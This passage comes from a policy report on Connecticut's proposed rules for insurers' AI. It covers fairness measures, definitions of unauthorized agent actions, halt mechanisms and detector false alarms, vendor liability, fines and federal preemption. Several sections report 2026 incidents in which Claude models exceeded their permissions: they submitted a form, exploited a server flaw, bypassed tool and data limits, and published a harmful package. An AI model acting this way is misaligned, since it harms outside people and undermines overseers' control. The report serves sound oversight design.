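| Fraudulent claims flagged | 80 | 40 |
| Honest claims flagged | 80 | 40 |
| All honest claims | 900 | 950 |
| Share of honest claims flagged | 8.9% | 4.2% |

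A flag means the same in both groups, yet an honest customer in group A is about twice as likely to face an investigation. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, showed that this follows from arithmetic. If p is the share of claims that are fraudulent, c is the share of fraud the flag catches, and v is the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent, then

share of honest claims flagged = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − v) ÷ v × c

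If c and v are the same for both groups but p differs, the result must differ, unless the flag is never applied to an honest customer (v is 1) or never catches fraud.

The insurer could lower group A's figure to 4.2% by flagging fewer of its claims. If half of the flagged claims were still fraudulent, it would then catch only 38% of the fraud in group A, against 80% in group B. Or it could keep catching 80% in both groups and accept that flagged claims are more likely to be fraudulent in one group than in the other.

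The same conflict arises in pricing. If one group's claims cost $600 a year on average and another's cost $750, an insurer cannot both match premiums to costs and charge the two groups the same average premium.

The choice of fairness measure should depend on who suffers from a mistake. For premiums, calibration is the better measure, because undercharging one customer means others pay more, and Connecticut's rating law is about risk. For fraud flags, the honest customer who waits weeks for a payment bears most of the harm, so the share of honest claims flagged in each group matters most. If Connecticut asks insurers only to show that their AI is fair, each can choose whichever measure its system passes.

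## What counts as an unauthorized AI action, and how to halt one

Connecticut's proposal would require insurers to test the accuracy and fairness of decisions their AI has already made. In Rodriguez's summary, they would also need ways to halt "unauthorized AI actions" while a system is running. How much insurers would have to do depends on what counts as "unauthorized".

### Wrong, unauthorized and unlawful

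An action is unauthorized if it goes beyond what the insurer has permitted the AI system to do, regardless of whether the action is correct or lawful.

A wrong output is a mistake in a task the system is allowed to perform. If an insurer asks a model to estimate the cost of a $9,000 repair and it returns $6,000, the estimate is wrong, but the model hasn't exceeded its authority. Better testing may prevent similar errors.

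An AI system's action can also be illegal even when the insurer has authorized it. For example, an insurer might set up an agent to refuse water damage claims without investigating them. Each refusal is authorized, but refusing claims this way as a general practice violates Connecticut's claims law, and the people who authorized it are at fault.

It would be more practical to define "unauthorized" by the insurer's permissions than by whether an action is lawful, because a halt mechanism has to recognize an unauthorized action as it happens. Software can check almost instantly whether a payment exceeds a limit, but lawyers can argue for years about whether an investigation was reasonable. Since no company can give permission to break the law, the insurer would also have to check those permissions against the law before granting them.

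That definition has a serious loophole. An insurer could write that its agent "may take any step needed to resolve a claim", and then nothing the agent did would count as unauthorized. The Department could close the loophole by listing a few actions that no insurer may leave to an AI system alone, such as denying medical care.

### Four things a claims agent might do

The simplest example of an unauthorized action is an AI agent paying a valid $40,000 claim when its limit is $5,000. The payment is correct and lawful, but the agent wasn't authorized to make it. Even a dollar limit needs careful wording. If the agent sends a New Haven family $4,000 for a plumber, $4,000 for carpets and $4,000 for a hotel, it has paid $12,000 without any single payment exceeding the limit. The insurer has to decide whether the limit applies to each payment or to the whole claim.

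Whether an AI agent exceeds its authority by denying a claim without human review depends on the insurer's rules. If they require a person to review every denial, the agent's denial is unauthorized, even if the policy plainly excludes the loss. If a law requires the review but the insurer lets the agent deny claims alone, the denial is unlawful but authorized, and a halt mechanism that checks only the insurer's permissions would not stop it.

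Suppose a visitor slips on the family's wet floor and files a claim for a back injury. The agent e-mails the visitor's doctor to ask about earlier back trouble, though nobody has told it whether to do this. A human adjuster might properly send the same e-mail if the visitor had signed a release for medical records.

The e-mail is unauthorized if the agent may do only what the insurer has listed, but allowed if the agent may do anything the insurer hasn't forbidden. A list of permitted actions is much safer than a list of forbidden ones, because nobody can think of everything an agent shouldn't do. Access to e-mail doesn't give the agent permission to write to doctors, since it may have needed that access only to write to the visitor.

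It is harder to judge whether an action was authorized when the instruction was vague. For example, a supervisor tells an agent to "get the old water claims closed by Friday." Sixty of the claims are waiting for plumbers' invoices, so the agent closes them for lack of documents and writes to the families. The supervisor did ask for closed claims. If an overeager employee had done this, a manager would probably ask what the supervisor would have said if the employee had checked first. Software can't reliably determine that, and after 60 complaints the supervisor may remember giving a narrower instruction.

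Under a firmer rule, instructions can determine which of the listed actions the agent takes, but can't add to the list. If closing an unpaid claim isn't on the list, a supervisor's message doesn't authorize it.

The supervisor also set a task that the agent couldn't complete properly, because the invoices hadn't arrived. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, advises outside testers to confirm that a task is solvable before giving it to an agent. An agent that can't complete a task will often look for another way, which makes it more likely to act outside the intended scope. An insurer's agents therefore need a permitted way to report that they can't finish.

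### Agents that exceeded their permissions in 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes the cases closest to office work. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. In other cases it exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and bypassed limits in one of its own tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state or local agencies.

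Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal, but one of the cases was an invented tip to the police, according to *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026). *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. The form submission should interest insurers most, because submitting forms would be a large part of a claims agent's work.

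More serious incidents happened in cybersecurity tests, in which testers ask a model to break into a simulated network. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 such a task with internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

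In another test, Claude put a harmful software package online. Fortune (2026) reported that the package was available for about an hour and that 15 real systems installed it. None of the organizations affected by the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July had noticed the intrusions before hearing about them.

The nine-in-43 rate does not apply to claims agents, because the testers had asked the models to attack computer systems and had switched off their cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use. However, it also found that in the incidents it disclosed itself, the models did harm without departing from the narrow exercise they had been given. A claims agent told to close a set of claims by Friday would also have a narrow assignment, and could do harm while carrying it out.

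When Anthropic replayed its own incidents with newer models, the rate of severely harmful actions fell from 82% to between 31% and 33%, according to Security Affairs' *A New Claude’s Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*. These scenarios were already known to cause trouble, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often an agent misbehaves in general. The improvement is large, but an insurer couldn't safely rely on the model alone to avoid harmful actions.

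The incidents may help explain why Connecticut's proposal includes a halt. *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI* (Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026) reports that 26 state and territorial attorneys general, including Connecticut's, urged Congress in September to regulate AI and warned that it "could soon threaten our financial system". The connection is only plausible, because the attorney general and the Department are separate offices.

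### What an insurer needs before it can stop an agent

An insurer first needs to put in writing which actions each agent may take, on which kinds of claims and up to what amount, and which outsiders it may contact. Wherever possible, the insurer should also build these limits into its other software. For example, if the payment system rejects anything above $5,000 from the agent, the limit holds even when the agent fails to follow its instructions.

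The wording of those instructions also matters. Anthropic now asks testers to state boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as descriptions, such as "You do not have internet access". In its July incidents, testers had told the models that they had no internet access when they did, which may have made the models less likely to treat the systems they found as real. An insurer has a similar problem if it tells its agent "you cannot e-mail doctors" and the e-mail turns out to work, because the agent has been told something false and has not been forbidden to send e-mail. "Do not e-mail doctors" would still forbid it. Security Affairs reported that in one replayed incident, the model stopped only after researchers clearly said that it had no authorization.

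The insurer also needs a log of every action, with the time, the claim, the instruction the agent was following and what changed. The agent shouldn't be able to edit this log. The insurer needs to know which logs to search, too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first search of roughly 141,000 records that missed a set in which the models had internet access. The missed set contained a fourth incident, from January, which the company found only after locating those records in August.

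An insurer needs a way to detect unauthorized actions and someone with the authority to stop them. If its agents run overnight, someone with that authority needs to be on duty then. That person shouldn't need approval from the head of claims, whose monthly targets may depend on the agents. It makes sense to let many employees stop an agent but only a few restart it, because a mistaken stop is usually easier to correct than a mistaken payment run. Bulletin MC-25 calls for insurers to set out chains of command for AI, but it doesn't call for anyone to be on duty.

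Halting agents quickly matters because they act quickly. An insurer whose agents take 10,000 actions a day averages about seven a minute. If it takes 20 minutes to reach the right manager, the agents will take about 140 more actions before then. A timed practice run would show how long a halt takes.

Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it did, so the insurer needs a procedure for reversing each type of action, such as recalling a payment, reopening a claim, reinstating a policy, or writing to a family to withdraw a letter. The log should show which steps the agent completed, since an agent stopped partway may have promised a payment without sending it.

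Finally, people have to take over the work. Suppose agents handle 1,000 claims a day and a person needs half an hour for each. Replacing the agents would take 500 hours of work a day, or more than 60 adjusters. An insurer with ten adjusters could process 160 claims a day, so its backlog would grow by 840 claims daily. Its managers would be very reluctant to halt the agents, even if the shutdown button worked well.

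Many insurers will also depend on a vendor. In guideline 4.2, the Connecticut Insurance Department suggests that vendor contracts include audit rights and cooperation with regulators' inquiries, but it doesn't mention a right to have the system stopped. An insurer can partly protect itself by controlling the agent's access to its payment and e-mail systems, so that it can cut the agent off without calling the vendor.

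### Blocking an action, suspending an agent, stopping the system

A halt can be small or large, and a rule that asks only for "mechanisms to halt" leaves the size open.

| Halt | What stops | What continues | When it fits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocking one action | A single payment, letter or denial | The agent's other work | The action breaks a fixed limit |
| Suspending one agent | Everything that agent is doing | Other agents | One agent breaks several limits, or does something serious once |
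| Stopping the whole system | Every agent that uses the same software | Work that people do by hand | A shared fault, such as a bad update |

Blocking is the only halt that prevents the action itself, since the others only prevent later actions. Suspending one agent also achieves little if 50 others run on the same model with the same faulty instructions, because the next agent to pick up the claim may do the same thing.

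After its incidents, Anthropic used halts of all these sizes. It built a classifier, a model that sorts actions into categories, to spot attempts to probe or escape a test environment. The classifier blocks a flagged action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also paused whole programs, including outside cybersecurity testing of unreleased models and, for several weeks, some of the higher-risk training. An insurer can't pause claims for a month the way an AI developer can pause an experiment, because the effect on the public would be much greater.

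### Nine real alarms out of 109

Fixed limits catch an unauthorized $40,000 payment with almost no mistakes. They are much less useful for catching a letter that promises too much or an action that goes beyond its instructions, so insurers will probably also use detectors that estimate whether an action looks unauthorized. These detectors make mistakes, and because unauthorized actions are rare, most of their alarms can be false.

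Suppose an insurer's agents take 10,000 actions a day, and 10 of them are unauthorized. A detector catches 90% of the unauthorized actions and wrongly flags 1% of the authorized ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unauthorized | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Authorized | 100 | 9,890 | 9,990 |
| Total | 109 | 9,891 | 10,000 |

Only nine of the 109 alarms, or about 8%, are real, even though the detector's maker describes it as 90% accurate on bad actions and 99% accurate on good ones.

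Whether that is acceptable depends on what an alarm triggers. If each alarm blocks one action until a person reviews it, the insurer delays about 100 proper actions a day. Reviewing all 109 alarms at ten minutes each takes about 18 hours, or the work of two or three employees, which many insurers could afford.

Automatically suspending the agent is much more disruptive. If 100 agents each take 100 actions a day, the chance that an agent gets through the day without a false alarm is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. The insurer would therefore wrongly suspend roughly 63 agents every day. If any alarm stopped the whole system and someone restarted it each time, the system would stop about every 13 minutes.

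Reducing false alarms helps far more than catching every unauthorized action, which would add one real alarm a day. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would remove about 90 false alarms a day, and nearly half of the remaining 19 alarms would be real.

A second check can do something similar. If it confirms 90% of the real alarms and only 5% of the false ones, about 13 alarms remain, eight of them real. But the insurer now misses two unauthorized actions a day instead of one. These figures hold only if the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is doubtful if both use similar language models.

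In its search for further incidents, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million records of its models' work and flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. It then used Claude to review the flagged records, and found nothing as severe as the four incidents it already knew about, which were also among them. That is about one serious incident for every 2.3 million flags. An insurer's alarms are only loosely comparable, because a web address is often harmless and Anthropic was looking only for severe cases. Anthropic was also searching past records, so no customer was waiting for a payment during the review.

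People who review mostly false alarms may stop taking them seriously. Anthropic found that reviewers checking its training environments, the practice tasks from which models learn, had dismissed some correct flags as false positives, and flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Planted cases would reveal this error, as they would for the clerk who follows risk scores.

Planting invented unauthorized actions is also the best way to measure how well the detector works. Only one of the 9,891 unflagged actions in the example is unauthorized, so a random sample of 300 has about a 3% chance of including it. An insurer that relied on such samples could easily conclude that its detector misses nothing.

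Based on these numbers, different halts could have different triggers. A breach of a fixed limit should block the action automatically. A detector's alarm should hold the action for a person to review, at least when the action is hard to undo. To decide when to halt the whole system, the insurer could track the total number of alarms. With only chance variation, the daily total would usually fall between about 90 and 130. If a faulty update raised the number of unauthorized actions from 10 to 60, the total would reach about 153, enough to justify stopping the system to investigate. The insurer should count alarms by the hour so that it doesn't have to wait until the end of the day to notice a problem.

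### When a halt comes too late or does harm

Some actions are over before anyone can react. The e-mail to the visitor's doctor takes a second to send, and the doctor can't unlearn what is in it. A stop button is nearly useless for actions like this, so the insurer has to prevent or delay them.

A short delay often does little harm. An insurer could hold an agent's outgoing e-mails for ten minutes and its larger payments for an hour while a detector, and perhaps a person, checks them. Most customers wouldn't notice. But even an hour could be too long for an agent that arranges emergency housing after a fire, so the insurer might let it book two nights in a hotel immediately and hold everything beyond that.

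Halting an AI system can also harm people. If an insurer stops its claims system for a week, families with valid claims wait for money, and some claims will pass legal deadlines, which can bring penalties. A halt can also delay an operation that needs a health insurer's approval, or keep a home buyer from getting proof of insurance in time to complete the purchase. The people harmed by a halt may greatly outnumber those the faulty agent would have harmed.

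Suppose an agent wrongly denies 1% of the 1,000 claims it handles each day. Stopping it for a day prevents ten wrongful denials but delays 990 correctly handled claims. The stop is clearly right if the wrongful denials are for cancer treatment and the delay is one day, but probably not if the errors are $20 underpayments and the backlog will take a month to clear. Because the size of the harm matters as much as the number of errors, an insurer should decide before an emergency which errors would justify a stop.

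A partial halt will often be better than a full halt or none. The insurer could stop the agent from denying claims but let it keep approving those below a limit, while people handle the rest. If the fault is in the approvals, the insurer could restrict the agent to collecting documents. The insurer should also rank the waiting claims by deadline and urgency, because handling them in order of arrival can put a claim for a damaged carpet ahead of one for an operation.

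Penalizing unauthorized actions without considering the downsides of halts would encourage insurers to halt their AI systems too often. But counting every late claim against insurers, even during a justified halt, would discourage them from halting at all. Connecticut could reduce both problems by asking insurers to record why they halted a system, how long the halt lasted and how many customers it delayed.

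### Europe's stop button and New York's questions

The European Union has already written a stop requirement into law. Under Article 14 of its AI Act, developers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, and to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state."

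Halting an AI system doesn't always leave it in a "safe state". For example, it might freeze after promising a payment but before recording the promise. Connecticut could borrow the phrase and require that, after a halt, the insurer can tell which actions are finished, half done or not yet begun.

Article 14 applies whether or not an action is authorized. The person in charge must be able to stop a system even when it is doing what its owner permitted, so an insurer that gave its system an unlawful permission would still have to meet the requirement. But being able to stop a system doesn't ensure that anyone will, and the article sets no limit on how long stopping it may take.

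In insurance, the EU's high-risk category covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals' life and health policies. It leaves out home and car insurance, and an agent that handles burst-pipe claims would generally fall outside it. Connecticut's proposal seems broader because it covers claims. Europe's requirement for these systems is not yet in force. EU lawmakers agreed to postpone it from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

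In about the same week as Connecticut's proposal, New York's Department of Financial Services asked companies for information on AI agents that deal with consumers, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Regulator Wants to Know How AI Is Being Used* (2026). The request covers benefits and risks, data and training, cybersecurity, and "Agent Actions and Controls". Kaitlin Asrow, the acting superintendent, said the answers would inform future policy.

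Asking first helps when regulators know so little about which agents insurers use and what those agents may do, but it leaves consumers without a specific rule for longer. The focus on consumer-facing agents could also miss other important ones. For example, an agent that scores claims for fraud may never communicate with customers, but it can decide whose payments are delayed.

New York's inquiry raises a problem that a rule about insurers' own systems would not cover. Insurance Journal reported that consumers are using agents to compare prices, make purchases and cancel subscriptions. The New Haven family's agent might accept a $6,000 settlement for $9,000 of damage without asking the family. The insurer's agent would have stayed within its limits, so the insurer's detector would have nothing to flag. To prevent this, the insurer would have to confirm the settlement with a member of the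 family before closing the claim.

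## Who answers for the system and how the state can enforce the rules

If software underpays the New Haven family by $3,000, the family can complain about its insurer. The family has no contract with the company that built the software and probably doesn't know its name.

### Why the insurer answers for a vendor's model

Connecticut's insurance laws apply to the decision and to the licensed company that made it. A software vendor usually has no insurance license for the Connecticut Insurance Department to suspend. In Bulletin MC-25, the Department states that the rating laws apply however an insurer developed its rates. An insurer that charges an unlawful premium because of a model it bought is in the same legal position as one that calculated the premium by hand.

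The rule also makes practical sense because the insurer chose the vendor, decided which claims to run through the model, and can stop using it, while the family controlled none of this. If a vendor's mistake excused the insurer, insurers would have a reason to buy their riskiest models from vendors.

The rule can be hard on a careful insurer whose vendor sold it a model with a fault that no reasonable test would have found. The insurer's contract may let it recover its losses from the vendor, but the family shouldn't have to wait for its $3,000 while the two companies argue.

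Bulletin MC-25 has three guidelines on vendors. Under guideline 4.1, an insurer should examine the vendor and its system well enough to ensure that decisions "will meet the legal standards imposed on the Insurer itself." Guideline 4.2 suggests contract terms that let the insurer audit the vendor, or receive reports from qualified auditors, and that require the vendor to cooperate with regulators. Guideline 4.3 covers carrying out those audits and checks.

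### When the vendor won't disclose its model

The Department suggests those contract terms only "where appropriate and available." If a vendor refuses to allow audits, the term isn't available, and the insurer can still sign the contract without departing from the guideline.

Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, told state regulators in August that two controls, the right to test a vendor's system and notice of important updates, can be "much harder to obtain" than others (NAIC, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group*, minutes, 2026). A large insurer can threaten to switch vendors, but one with 2,000 claims a year has little bargaining power.

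Trade secrecy is a poor excuse for not testing a model's results, because an insurer can learn a lot about a model without seeing inside it. The insurer can run old claims with known answers through the software, and it can change one detail of a claim at a time. If the damage estimate for a burst pipe falls when only the ZIP code changes, the insurer should ask the vendor why.

A vendor's secrecy is a bigger obstacle to other checks. Outside tests can't show where the vendor got its training data, and they reveal little about rare claims that the insurer has no examples of. To check either, the insurer needs the vendor's records or an auditor both companies trust. If the vendor refuses both, outside tests may be enough for software that sorts mail, but an insurer shouldn't use the product to deny medical care.

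Imsirovic also warned that many insurers may depend on the same vendor while each sees only its own part of the problem. A fault in a popular roof-scoring model could raise premiums at ten companies at once, and each might dismiss it as a small oddity. The Department is better placed to notice the pattern. It can ask for an insurer's inventory of models during an examination, but it would need inventories from most of the market to find out which vendors insurers rely on most.

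### The NAIC's plan for vendors

The NAIC is drafting a framework that would place some duties directly on vendors. According to the NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee Aug. 14, 2026, Minutes* (2026), the draft covers pricing and underwriting in property and casualty insurance, such as home and car policies. It would not cover health insurers' models or software that estimates damage or scores claims for fraud. Connecticut's proposal covers claims, so insurers would still have to negotiate with the vendors of claims software on their own.

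The NAIC received 11 comment letters on the draft. One complaint was that vendors would have to certify compliance they can't control. The concern is reasonable because a vendor can vouch for the accuracy of its roof scores but not for an insurer's decision to refuse everyone who scores below 40. The NAIC could address it by limiting the certificate to the vendor's own work. Other commenters questioned whether registration would really be voluntary, given the draft's restrictions on use, and asked for an objective definition of a "material change" to a model.

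In August, the drafters hoped to have a version of the framework ready for possible adoption at the NAIC's fall meeting in November. The NAIC does not make law, so even if adopted, the framework would not bind vendors in Connecticut until the state wrote it into its own rules.

### What the Department can demand to see

The Department can open a market conduct examination as part of its periodic monitoring of insurers or because consumers have complained. Under Bulletin MC-25, it may ask an insurer for:

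- its written AIS Program, and any AI systems that the program leaves out
- the thresholds and measurements it uses to judge its models
- its contracts with AI vendors, including terms on data sources, confidentiality and cooperation with regulators
- its checks on each vendor before and after buying
- test results for vendors' systems, including evaluations of model drift

The request about systems outside the program may be the most useful, since an insurer could have excellent records for the models its program governs and none for a model left outside it. The Department can also hire outside specialists, and would probably need to for a complicated model.

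Complaints are a weak way to find faulty AI because a family that receives a low offer can't tell whether software produced it. Miguel Romero of the NAIC said at the August committee meeting that consumers increasingly use AI to generate complaints, which can make it harder for regulators to identify the underlying issue and check the facts.

If the commissioner believes an insurer has committed an unfair practice, the Department can go further than an examination. *Connecticut Unfair Insurance Practices Act (CUIPA)* (Kaminski Leduc, 2022), a report for the state legislature, explains that the commissioner can hold a hearing, subpoena witnesses and require relevant books and records. If someone refuses, the commissioner can ask a court to order compliance. The commissioner could presumably use these powers on a vendor that won't answer an insurer's questions, although a vendor in another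 state might resist.

### What a violation costs

The unfair practices act lists violations, such as refusing claims as a general business practice without a reasonable investigation. If an insurer is found in violation after a hearing, the commissioner must order it to stop and can fine it if the practice is one the act lists. A separate statute, *Sec. 38a-591k. Violations. Notice and hearing. Penalties. Appeal* (Trellis), sets lower fines for companies that review whether medical care is necessary.

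| Violation | Maximum for each violation | Maximum in total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Listed unfair practice | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| Listed unfair practice, committed knowingly | $25,000 | $250,000 in any six months |
| Breach of the rules for reviewing medical care | $1,500 | $15,000, unless the company knew or should have known |
| Breach of the commissioner's order to stop an unfair practice | $50,000 | No total stated |

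These fines are small when software repeats a mistake across many claims. Suppose an insurer keeps $3 million because its claims model wrongly refuses 1,000 claims averaging $3,000, and the commissioner proves an unfair claims practice. If the insurer didn't act knowingly, the largest fine is $50,000, or $50 for each refused claim. Even a knowing violation would cost at most $250 a claim if all the refusals fell within six months. In both cases, the fine reaches its limit at the tenth violation.

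The commissioner can also order an insurer to return "any sums obtained" through an unfair practice. That plainly covers an excessive premium. It less clearly covers a claim the insurer should have paid, since the insurer kept that money rather than taking it from the customer. The customer may still be able to sue. The commissioner's order doesn't release the insurer from liability under other laws, according to FindLaw's *Connecticut General Statutes Title 38A. Insurance § 38a-817*.

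The commissioner can impose a far heavier penalty, suspending or revoking an insurer's license, if the insurer knew or reasonably should have known that it was violating the act. But taking a large insurer's license would force its customers to find new coverage, so the Department is unlikely to do it over one faulty model.

The fines become serious once the commissioner has ordered an insurer to stop. An insurer that disobeyed the order could owe up to $50 million if its model wrongly refused another 1,000 claims. The halt mechanism in Connecticut's proposal would help the insurer avoid this, because a company that can't quickly turn off its claims model could commit a new violation with each claim the model handles.

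The lower fines for medical reviews seem inadequate, because wrongly refusing an operation can do much more harm than wrongly pricing a roof. But Kaminski Leduc's list of unfair practices also includes breaches of the state's rules on reviewing medical care, so the commissioner may be able to seek the higher fines instead.

The maximum fine is five times as high for a knowing violation as for an unknowing one, which gives insurers a reason not to test their models. If an insurer tests its model, finds a fault and keeps using it, the test results are evidence that it knew. Without them, it can more easily plead ignorance. The license penalty partly corrects this because it applies even if an insurer only should have known about the violation. A duty to test would correct it better because insurers could no longer benefit from avoiding tests.

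There is little public sign of enforcement so far. None of the Department's press releases in 2026, up to 12 November, announced a penalty over an insurer's AI, though the Department may have asked companies to fix problems during confidential examinations. The best-known attempts to hold insurers responsible for their software are the private lawsuits against Cigna, UnitedHealth and State Farm.

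### If the proposal is binding, and if it is guidance

Bulletin MC-25 creates no new duties, so to act against an insurer that never tests its AI, the Department must connect the missing tests to a violation, such as unfairly discriminatory premiums or claims denied without investigation. That takes time, and the violation will already have harmed customers.

If the proposal becomes a binding rule, the Department could act against an insurer for not testing its AI and tell it to start, even if no one had lost money. It could also object to an AI agent that nobody can stop, even if the agent had so far done nothing wrong. An examiner would only need to ask for the test reports and a demonstration that the agent can be stopped.

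A binding rule would still need a penalty. The fines in the unfair practices act apply to the practices it lists, which don't include failing to test AI. The commissioner can pursue an unlisted practice, but must hold a hearing and then have the attorney general ask a court to order the company to stop. Kaminski Leduc describes no fine at that stage. Connecticut would therefore have to add failure to test to the list, create a separate penalty, or find an existing one that applies.

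Whichever form the proposal takes, the insurer would still answer for its vendor's model, and the Department could still examine the company and demand its records. Passing the tests wouldn't excuse an unlawful denial. The insurer would still owe the money on a claim it wrongly refused, even if the model was right about the other 99%.

New guidance could have some effect without creating a duty. If the Department states clearly which tests it expects, an insurer that skips them will find it harder to argue that it couldn't have known about a fault.

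### A questionnaire for insurers in twelve states

The NAIC has been developing a common set of questions that states can use when they examine insurers' AI. It first called them the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, and has renamed them the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement to reduce confusion about their purpose. As PYMNTS explained, the document isn't a certification, a rating system or a new law. Foley & Lardner's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* lists its four parts:

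- Exhibit A measures how much the insurer uses AI.
- Exhibit B covers how it governs AI and manages the risks, in a narrative or a checklist.
- Exhibit C asks for details of its high-risk systems.
- Exhibit D asks about the data in its models.

A regulator can start with Exhibit A and use the other exhibits where the answers raise concerns. States may change the questions or choose not to use them.

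Connecticut is one of 12 states in a pilot that began in March 2026 and was due to run through September. The others are California, Colorado, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Most states chose between one and ten insurers, and two chose more than ten, according to the March minutes of the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026). The states chose fewer health insurers than life insurers or property and casualty insurers, so the pilot is likely to reveal least about denials of medical care.

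In June, the NAIC presented the first lessons, which were mostly about the questionnaire. Some questions and definitions needed clarifying, and insurers were eager to comment. The amount of AI in use varied widely between companies and types of insurance. These lessons don't show whether the insurers' systems are accurate or fair.

On 17 September, Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reported that the NAIC had widened the pilot, amid growing concern about AI among people in the industry that builds it. Bulletin MC-25 already treats machine learning as a kind of AI, so Connecticut could have asked about it anyway. The change probably matters most for the predictive models that score applicants and claims, which an insurer that defines AI narrowly might have left out of its answers. The NAIC planned to finish the supplement at its November meeting.

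The August meeting on the pilot may have influenced Connecticut's proposal, made less than four months later, to require that insurers have a way to halt AI. Imsirovic told the regulators there, including Hershman, that a company using AI agents should be able to show a "kill switch" that returns the process to a safe state. Mary Block of Vermont liked the idea and compared it to planning for the sudden loss of a key employee. Hershman noted that different types of AI carry different risks and need different controls.

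Imsirovic considers a monitoring dashboard weak evidence if it never leads the company to change anything. He suggested that insurers should be able to show a case in which an employee challenged the AI's result, changed it or stopped the process. Examiners will learn more by asking for such a case than by asking only for the written policy.

### Connecticut's general AI law

Insurers also have to consider this autumn's Connecticut Artificial Intelligence Responsibility and Transparency Act. Cueto warned insurance brokers in a headline that their clients "think their tech vendor is handling it". Insurers could wrongly assume the same about the Department's rules.

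It is unclear how far the act applies to insurers' own decisions. In September the state comptroller requested rules on every state-regulated health plan, which suggests that the act leaves at least part of health insurance uncovered. Legislators can exempt insurers from a general AI law, or treat compliance with insurance rules as compliance with that law, as Colorado did in 2024. An exemption in Connecticut would make the Department's proposal more important, because without the proposal, state law might contain no specific duty to test an insurer's AI. Without an exemption, an insurer could have to explain the same model to two state agencies under two sets of definitions.

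### The federal question

Federal law normally overrides conflicting state law. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act, however, a federal statute doesn't override a state law that regulates the business of insurance unless the federal statute "specifically relates to the business of insurance." If Congress banned state AI laws without mentioning insurance, Connecticut would have a good argument that its rules for insurers survived. Congress could defeat that argument by naming insurance in the ban.

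The protection is probably weaker for rules that make AI developers register or disclose their models than for rules that make insurers test those models. Deciding a claim is clearly part of the business of insurance, but writing software may not be.

President Trump opposes most state regulation of AI. In December 2025 he issued Executive Order 14365, which set up a task force to challenge state laws that are more than "minimally burdensome" and threatened some states' federal funding. Levy (2026), in *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations*, reported in June that the White House had given no indication that it had sued a state or withheld money under the order. The White House had also said it wouldn't target laws that protect consumers. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force would have to persuade a court.

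In March 2026 the White House published a framework for Congress, which the NAIC's staff summarized for state regulators. In the framework, the White House asks Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" but to preserve general laws that protect consumers. It also prefers existing regulators for each industry to a new federal AI agency. In insurance, most of those regulators are state departments, so a testing rule for insurers fits the framework fairly well.

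The framework would also stop states from regulating how developers build AI models or holding developers liable when others use those models unlawfully. If Congress agreed, Connecticut might be able to hold only the insurer responsible, even when the fault was in the vendor's model.

The 26 attorneys general who wrote to Congress in September want nearly the opposite. They asked for federal oversight of AI safety testing and government investigations of AI incidents, with public findings. They insisted that any federal law leave state AI laws intact and let state officials enforce the federal law, Connecticut Daily Intel reported. William Tong, Connecticut's attorney general, said the state was doing everything it could alone but needed "coherent, cohesive leadership from Washington."

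The letter is mainly about the companies that develop the most advanced AI, so a law based on it wouldn't directly help a family with a denied claim. Such a law could help insurers choose safer products, though. A public report on why an agent ignored its limits would give an insurer information the vendor might not volunteer.

### What insurers and consumer advocates object to

The views below all predate the December proposal and concern earlier rules, the NAIC's questionnaire or its plan for vendors.

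Several of the 11 comment letters on vendors included complaints about duplicating existing state filings and oversight. According to Fenwick's *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States*, the NAIC designed its questionnaire to fit into existing examinations. That helps, but each state may change the questions, so an insurer that operates in many states could still receive many versions. States would remove much of the extra work by accepting one set of core answers and asking only for local additions.

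Cost is a stronger objection for small companies. Anthony Habayeb of Monitaur, which works on AI governance, told regulators in March that the burden is greater for regional and smaller insurers. States can reduce that burden by asking less about low-risk systems. They will also have costs, because the Department needs people who can understand the test reports.

Insurers also worry that regulators will expose their trade secrets. In March, David Snyder of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association, a trade group, asked whether the NAIC's questionnaire would stay confidential. Pennsylvania's commissioner said the state would use it in financial analysis, and Iowa's commissioner said the state would use it under its examination powers. Both said the answers would stay confidential. But some pilot states sent the questions as a more general inquiry, and neither commissioner addressed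 that case. Connecticut should specify which legal protection applies before it asks for a vendor's formula.

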